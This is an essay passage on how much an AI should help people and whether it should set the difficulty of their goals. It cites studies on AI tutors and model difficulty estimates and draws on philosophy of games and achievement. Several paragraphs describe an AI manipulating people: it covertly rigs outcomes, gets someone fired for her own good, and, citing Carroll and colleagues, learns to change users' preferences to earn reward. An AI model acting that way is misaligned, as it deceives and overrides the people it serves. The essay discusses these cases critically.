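The kind of help matters as well. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that people were less satisfied and produced worse work when they had only a passive part in the early creative stage. It adds that better writers may lose more from this. By contrast, *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which students' motivation rose with AI-assisted teaching. Help may well motivate a student if it gets her past a problem she could not have solved, but it may not if she could have done the work herself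 and wanted to.

Access to help can also reduce the amount of work people do. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course website by 0.90. If the standard deviation of grades is 10 points, the drop in grades is nearly 4 points. The evidence for the fall in grades was weaker than for the fall in activity, and students may have done some of their studying with the tutor rather than on the website. The trial is still evidence against the assumption that students will use extra help only to do more.

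None of these studies tested whether people choose harder tasks when an AI can help them. A registered trial by Kuruvila, Serra-Garcia and Song (2025), *Choosing Challenge*, tests how access to AI affects performance and people's willingness to take on longer or more difficult tasks. Its registry entry listed no results, and the trial is due to run until the end of 2026.

### Whether an AI can tell what people find hard

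To leave Ruth the right amount of work, an assistant has to know which parts she would find hard. It could ask her, but *TeachLM* (2025) informally tested the learning modes of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found that all three spent almost no time establishing what a student already knew, what they wanted to learn or why. An assistant that doesn't ask has to judge difficulty from the task itself.

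In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 21 language models, the most advanced of which was GPT-5, estimate the difficulty of questions from four exams. They gave each model the correct answer along with each question. They then compared the estimates with real students' results using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both rank the questions in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

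| Exam | Questions | Average correlation with difficulty for students | Share of students' hardest third that over 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 25.5% |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.41 | 32.2% |

The average correlation across all four exams was 0.28. On typical data, a model with that correlation would pick the harder of two questions about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. More capable models were not reliably better. GPT-4.1 had the highest average, 0.44, while GPT-5 scored 0.34. The more advanced models also tended to underestimate difficulty and give all the questions similar ratings. Their estimates agreed more with one another than with the students' results, so a second model's estimate would not be much of a check on the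 first.

One reason is that a model that solves nearly everything can't learn much from its own failures. Li and colleagues treated the models as students and estimated how difficult each question was for them, using the logit model with skill and difficulty in place of utilities.

If one question has a difficulty of 0 on this scale and another has a difficulty of 2, a learner with a skill of 1 gets the first right 73% of the time and the second 27% of the time. A model with a skill of 5 gets them right 99% and 95% of the time. The learner would find the second question much harder, but it would take dozens of attempts at each question to detect a difference in the model's results. On the medical exam, more than 90% of the models solved three quarters of all the questions, so there were hardly any failures to compare.

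The correlation between how hard questions were for the models and how hard they were for students ranged from 0.13 to 0.39, depending on the exam. Li and colleagues say that this is even worse than the correlation for the models' own estimates of difficulty. In their figures, however, both correlations average 0.28 across the four exams, although the best models' estimates were clearly better than that. The models' ratings were also not a good guide to their own mistakes. Given one question that a model got wrong and one that it got right, the model had rated the one it got wrong as harder only 56% of the time on average, and 67% for GPT-5.

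The researchers also told the models to act as weak, average or strong students. A model that played a weak student convincingly would get more questions wrong, but accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. When GPT-5 played a weak student on the SAT maths questions, its score fell from 92.4% to 91.4%. Averaging a model's difficulty estimates across these roles improved them, raising GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute this to averaging out noise, not to the models imitating students well.

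They did not give the models examples of real students' mistakes or train them on students' answers, and either might work better. Newer models may also do better. But as models solve more of the questions that people get wrong, the models' failures will become even less useful for judging what people find hard. An assistant that has watched Ruth for months has better evidence in her results, which it can use to update its estimates as learning programs do. It would rely on its own judgement mostly for things she has never tried, such as phoning a Spanish dentist.

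Even with perfect estimates of difficulty, the assistant would still need to estimate how difficult each person wants a task to be. Suppose Ruth and her brother would each have a 50% chance of getting through that call. She might be delighted to attempt it, while he might dread it for a week. Difficulty estimates that had a correlation of 1 with students' exam results could not distinguish the two of them, because exam results don't record whether a student was glad to have tried.

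### Letting people set the amount of help

An assistant could avoid some of this guesswork by letting people decide how much it does. *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026) defines, for an experiment, three ways students often use AI, and an assistant could offer them as settings. As a tutor, it would give Ruth hints for her letter but no finished sentences. As a collaborator, it would draft some parts and leave others to her, and as a solver, it would write the letter.

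Software for professionals already has similar controls. Users of Claude Code can press a keyboard shortcut during a session to switch between permission modes, including one for planning and one for accepting edits. They can also press a key to interrupt Claude and keep the work done so far, as the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains. But giving permission is different from being involved in the work, since a programmer can approve forty changes one by one without writing a line of code or facing anything difficult.

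A setting that is easy to change can also give too much weight to brief moments of doubt. Suppose Ruth spends ten minutes on the subjunctive paragraph, and each minute there is a 10% chance that she feels like giving up and presses "finish it for me". Her chance of getting through all ten minutes without pressing it is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. So the assistant would usually finish the letter, even though she wanted to carry on 90% of the time. Once she has read the assistant's version, she can't go back to working it out herself.

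If the assistant waited a minute and then asked her to confirm, and her doubts were unrelated from one minute to the next, she would get the finished letter only about 8% of the time. If she was exhausted, or the letter had to go out that night, she would confirm, and the letter would be delayed by only a minute. A smaller first step, such as offering one verb before the paragraph, could also help.

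People can also pick the wrong setting when they choose calmly and in advance, because they often misjudge what they will enjoy. Ruth might choose the solver every time because she expects writing the letter to be miserable, and never find out that she likes it. The assistant would then have a long, consistent record of her choosing full help and no ratings of the alternative.

Labels such as "some help" also cause trouble, because they describe the share of the work and not its difficulty. If Ruth asks for some help and the assistant writes the subjunctive paragraph, it removes most of the difficulty but leaves her three quarters of the typing. She would do better to say which paragraph she wants to write herself.

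## Should an AI set the difficulty of people's goals?

Ruth can decide for herself which paragraph of her letter to write. A far more ambitious idea is that an AI should make decisions like this for everyone, in every part of life. A reader proposed it in reply to *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems*, which Nate Soares, a researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, posted on LessWrong in April 2023. The reader was thinking of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. It would look at the world as a game developer looks at a game, and would:

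1. learn which goals people want to achieve, from both their stated and their revealed preferences;
2. predict how difficult each person wants the pursuit of those goals to be;
3. adjust the world so that people can achieve any goal they think of, with an amount of effort that leaves them satisfied.

Step 2 is about difficulty, but step 3 is about effort. If everyone who makes the right effort succeeds, the only way to fail is to stop trying. Suppose the AI decides that twenty minutes of arguing is right for Ruth and makes sure that her landlord gives in after twenty. She has worked hard, but she could only have lost by hanging up. The AI could instead find her a dispute that she has a 60% chance of winning and not interfere with the result, so she may well lose her deposit. Game developers do something closer to this, since they design the level but don't usually decide who beats it.

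### The case for keeping things difficult

Soares agrees with people who worry that a life without problems would be terrible. He thinks people in a good future would probably be free to make real mistakes, but protected from horrific and irreversible consequences of a brief lapse of judgement. He calls this a long-term goal, and would give the first very powerful AIs a much narrower job.

His essay draws on fun theory, which LessWrong's *Fun Theory* defines as the study of how to design for fun in a future society. In "High Challenge", one of the theory's founding essays from December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a future in which machines do all the work and people play computer games. People get programs to help with the hard parts of the games. But then one programmer is making the game harder while another makes it easier. It would be simpler to write an easy game, and this ends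 with people staring at a screen that reads "YOU WIN".

Yudkowsky concludes that some goals are good to pursue as well as to reach, because their value depends on the whole course of events. He does not count curing cancer among them, because the result matters far more than the work of finding a cure.

The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but accepts rules that forbid carrying it there, because without those rules there would be no golf. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits argued that if people could meet all their other goals effortlessly, they would still play games.

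An article in the New Statesman (2019) points out that the fun of games doesn't explain why people admire great players, practise for years, or take pride in how they played. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks achievement explains this. The rules of a good game make success difficult, and in his view doing something difficult is worthwhile in itself. Gwen Bradford, who equates difficulty with intense effort, also counts it as part of what makes an achievement valuable.

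Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good*, disagree about how much of the value of games this explains. Tasioulas thinks the main good in games is play. C. Thi Nguyen emphasises the beauty players find in their own actions, such as elegance or grace. Hurka (2022) accepts that these experiences are valuable, but doubts they account for as much of the value of games as difficult achievement does. *Games and the Good Life* defends a view that includes both play and achievement.

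An AI that set the difficulty of Ruth's goals would have to decide whether achievement or play matters more. If achievement matters more, the AI might push her towards something hard by absolute standards, such as interpreting in court, even if she enjoyed it less. If play matters more, there may be nothing wrong with the vocabulary game. Nguyen, quoted by Hurka, writes that striving in most games is desirable only "when the challenge is of appropriate difficulty", but the AI would still have to find out what is appropriate for Ruth.

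Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) extends the question to nearly everything people do. *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking interview about these ideas, discusses how people would find purpose if AIs took over all labour. People without jobs might still exercise to keep fit, but in what Bostrom calls a plastic world, where technology can reshape almost anything, a pill could keep them fit instead. They would then need another reason to go for a run. This is the best argument for the reader's proposal, because an AI that removed every difficulty might also remove people's reasons for doing things.

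### Challenges that someone could remove

If an AI could recover Ruth's deposit in a second, she might feel silly arguing for it. Golfers don't feel silly for not carrying the ball to the hole, but nobody needs the ball to be there. Ruth needed the money, which probably helped make the argument exciting. Once the AI is available, she is arguing only because she has decided not to ask it for help.

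Another reader of Soares's essay suspected that a theoretical problem is more absorbing when civilisation depends on the answer, and proposed immersive simulations of problems such as curing cancer. People in such a simulation would have to forget that a cure already existed, or else work hard on something they knew was pointless.

Suits saw this danger. At the end of *The Grasshopper*, the hero describes a vision in which the people of utopia realise that their work is only a game and decide that their lives are hardly worth living. They begin to persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than those built by machines, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again.

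The best reply is that some goals can't be handed over to an AI, because it matters who achieves them. If Ruth promises to give a toast in Spanish at a friend's wedding, an AI can write a better one, but she has to give the toast herself to keep her promise. People can create such goals for one another even when nothing else needs doing. An AI that sets the difficulty of people's goals might therefore do better to help them make promises, start bands and enter competitions than to make it harder for them to pay their rent.

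### Choosing hardship for someone else

An AI might correctly predict that if Ruth lost her job, she would be pushed into a career she found far more satisfying. It would still be outrageous for the AI to get her fired. She might be glad of it ten years later, but she never agreed to it, and she had plans for those years.

The reader who made the proposal compares the result to what children expect from their families, but this is a poor defence of setting difficulty for adults. Parents set difficulty, for instance by letting a child struggle with her shoelaces, because the child can't yet judge for herself, and they are supposed to stop when she can.

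Adults can agree to difficulty in advance, though, without approving every part of it, as people do when they hire a running coach. Ruth could tell an AI that she is willing to fail up to half her exercises, that it must never risk her money, health or job, and that she can stop whenever she likes.

The right to stop doesn't bring back the problem of removable challenges, because quitting is different from winning on demand. Finishing a marathon is an achievement even though runners can leave at any point, because those who leave don't finish. A button that moved a runner to the finish line and gave her a medal would spoil the race. Similarly, Ruth could stop pursuing the landlord herself and let the AI recover her deposit. She would lose the victory but not the money, which is close to what Soares wants when he asks for room to fail without disproportionate punishment.

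### When people want incompatible difficulties

Ruth's proudest afternoon in Spanish presumably did not please her landlord, who would have preferred a tenant who gave up after a minute. An AI that arranged for everyone to achieve any goal they could think of would have to give both of them what they wanted, even though their goals conflicted.

The conflict can be measured in contests, such as Call of Duty matches. If two friends each want to win 70% of their chess games against each other, they can't both get what they want, because their win rates would add up to 140%.

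One solution is to supply opponents whose losses bother no one. If the friends play half their games against each other and win 50% of them, and play the other half against a weak program and win 90%, each wins 70% overall. But this doesn't help if they wanted to beat each other. Yudkowsky says that in a race, it matters that the other runners are real.

*Varieties of Doom* discusses a fictional superintelligence, CelestAI, that goes much further. It creates friends for each person, as the ideal cast for that person's life. These friends are full people with as much moral worth as the person they were made for, so what they want counts too. CelestAI could design them to enjoy their roles, but then it would be choosing their preferences to suit someone else. If the companions were not people, Ruth would have won her argument against something that only imitated a person.

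The reply to this objection is that most goals aren't contests. Ruth can learn Spanish without making anyone else worse at it, and an AI could help with such goals first. When goals conflict, the AI also needs a rule that people would accept as fair for dividing wins and losses.

### Whether satisfaction is the right target

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Lederman contrasts optimists and pessimists about a world in which AI does the work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has no doubt that the jobs of the future will "feel incredibly important and satisfying". Bill Gates has asked what purpose people would have if the big problems were solved. Lederman shares the pessimists' dread. Altman could be right about how the jobs will feel and still not have answered Gates, who was asking whether people would have anything left to do that mattered.

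Keller (2004) gives an example in which a person is satisfied without achieving his goal. Bill works for years on a novel and publishes it. Steve also planned to write a novel, but he wins the lottery, forgets the plan, and never regrets it. Winning does as much for Steve's self-esteem as publication does for Bill's. Keller's intuition is that Bill's life still goes better, because he achieved what he set out to achieve and can truthfully think "I did it".

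An AI that maximised satisfaction would have no reason to prefer Bill's life to Steve's, and Steve's would take less time to arrange. The same goes for people content with little. If someone had persuaded Ruth that she had no talent for languages, she might be delighted to order a coffee in Spanish, and the AI would have no reason to correct that belief.

One could require the AI to count only satisfaction that people would still feel if they knew the truth. Ruth would probably be much less proud of her argument if she learned that the AI had told the landlord when to give in, so the AI could not count that pride. But Steve already knows that he won a lottery, so this test does not distinguish him from Bill.

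Someone who thinks that only experiences matter can deny that Bill is better off, and it is hard to prove them wrong because Keller relies on an intuition. But the AI doesn't need to settle this dispute to take people's other wishes into account. *Fun Theory* warns against maximising one human value alone, and includes learning, love and challenge among the things people need. Ruth may care about speaking Spanish even on days when she would be happier without it. Her later satisfaction is useful evidence about whether a difficulty suited her, but the AI should not pursue that satisfaction at the expense of her goal.

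### Predictions that make themselves true

A further problem is that people get used to what they are given. Suppose Ruth would be most satisfied with exercises that she fails 40% of the time, but the AI estimates 10% and never offers her anything harder. Suppose also that each month her preferred difficulty moves a fifth of the way towards the difficulty she gets. After n months it will be

10% + 30% × 0.8ⁿ

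which is 18% after six months and 12% after a year. The AI's estimate was badly wrong at the start, but by the end it is nearly right. If the AI had started with an estimate of 70%, Ruth's preference would have risen to 68% in the same year, and the AI would have looked just as accurate.

The speed of change in this example is invented, and real preferences may move much less. The effect was small in the study where people chose harder problems after watching someone else do so. But testing the AI's predictions on new ratings would not reveal the problem, because the ratings would be genuine. Researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to different starting difficulties and see whether their preferences diverged.

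An AI might also change people's preferences because it gains from doing so. If it earns reward when Ruth is satisfied, it may earn more by teaching her to want something easy to provide than by giving her what she already wants. This can happen without anyone intending it. In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues modelled people whose reward functions change under an AI's influence. They showed that training methods that treat preferences as fixed can reward an AI for changing them in ways people may not want.

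Deciding which changes to allow is difficult. If only Ruth's present preferences count, the AI must not help her acquire a taste for poetry that she now finds tedious. Counting only her later preferences would allow any change that she ends up approving of, including brainwashing. Requiring a change to satisfy both sets of preferences is safer, but rules out changes that she can't yet imagine but would welcome. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the AI's objective when preferences change, and found that each either risked unwanted influence or made the AI too cautious.

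The best reply is that every alternative also influences people. Teachers and friends change what people want, and the vocabulary game has been changing what Ruth wants for a year. If an AI did nothing, the game would keep influencing her. This is a good argument against demanding that an AI have no influence, but it doesn't justify influence that she can't see. A Spanish teacher who wants her to love poetry will usually tell her so, and she can find another teacher. The AI could likewise tell her what it was trying to change and let her compare its choices with those of a different system.

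### Who should set the difficulty

The proposal has the AI set the difficulty of people's goals, but there are at least two alternatives. People could set the difficulty themselves while the AI carries out their choice. Or the AI could remove only hardship that nobody wants and change nothing else.

| Design | What the AI has to know | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| The AI sets the difficulty | Each person's goals, skill and preferred difficulty, and how its own choices will change them | People get the wrong amount of challenge, and may get used to it without noticing |
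| The person sets the difficulty | How hard each option would be for that person | The person has a bad experience, or never tries something they would have liked better |
| The AI removes only unwanted hardship | Which hardships people would want to be rid of | People go on suffering, or lose a struggle that they valued |

It hardly matters who sets the difficulty of Ruth's nightly exercises. On the earlier example curve, where her satisfaction peaks at a 30% chance of failing, an exercise she fails half the time lowers her satisfaction by 0.4 points out of 10. One she fails 70% of the time lowers it by 1.6 points, and she can do an easier one tomorrow. It matters more who sets the difficulty of her career, because a mistake could take years to show and she could not get those years back.

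Mistakes are also harder to notice when one AI makes them for everybody. People who misjudge how much difficulty they prefer can learn from one another, because some will choose too much challenge and others too little. But if one AI wrongly assumes that people dislike effort, everyone will get too little challenge, and they won't be able to compare themselves with anyone who got more.

Letting people decide avoids this, but they can ask only for what they can imagine. The computer scientist Conitzer compares an AI that follows human instructions to humans who serve ants according to the ants' own concepts. He worries that people's concepts may also be too limited to guide a far more capable helper. An AI could suggest things that Ruth has never considered, but then she would be choosing from options the AI had selected. If it offered only exercises with a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of failing,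 she might pick 15% every night, and the AI would still not learn that she wanted 40%.

Removing unwanted hardship requires the least knowledge about each person. An AI doesn't need a model of Ruth's tastes to know that she would rather not have cancer. But hardship "nobody wants" has to mean hardship that the people who suffer it don't want, since some people choose hardships such as sleeping on glaciers. The AI still has to ask, because the difficulty of writing a letter to a landlord, for example, can be welcome to one person and unwelcome to another.

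This design is still a good place to start, because people who enjoy doing something can usually carry on after an AI removes the need for it. People still sail across the Atlantic, though nobody needs to any more. But if an AI leaves a disease in place for the sake of those who find meaning in fighting it, the other people who suffer from the disease can't opt out. The argument is weaker for activities that depend on being needed. A nurse can't go on nursing for pleasure if nobody is ill, and some nurses would lose a great deal.

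An AI should probably remove serious hardship when the people suffering it want it gone, and let people set the difficulty of whatever they still choose to do. Some of them will choose badly. The AI can tell them if their past forecasts were wrong, or suggest that they try something harder, but it should not quietly make the change for them. Ruth could also ask it to set the difficulty for a month, within limits she had agreed to, and take the decision back if she didn't like the result.
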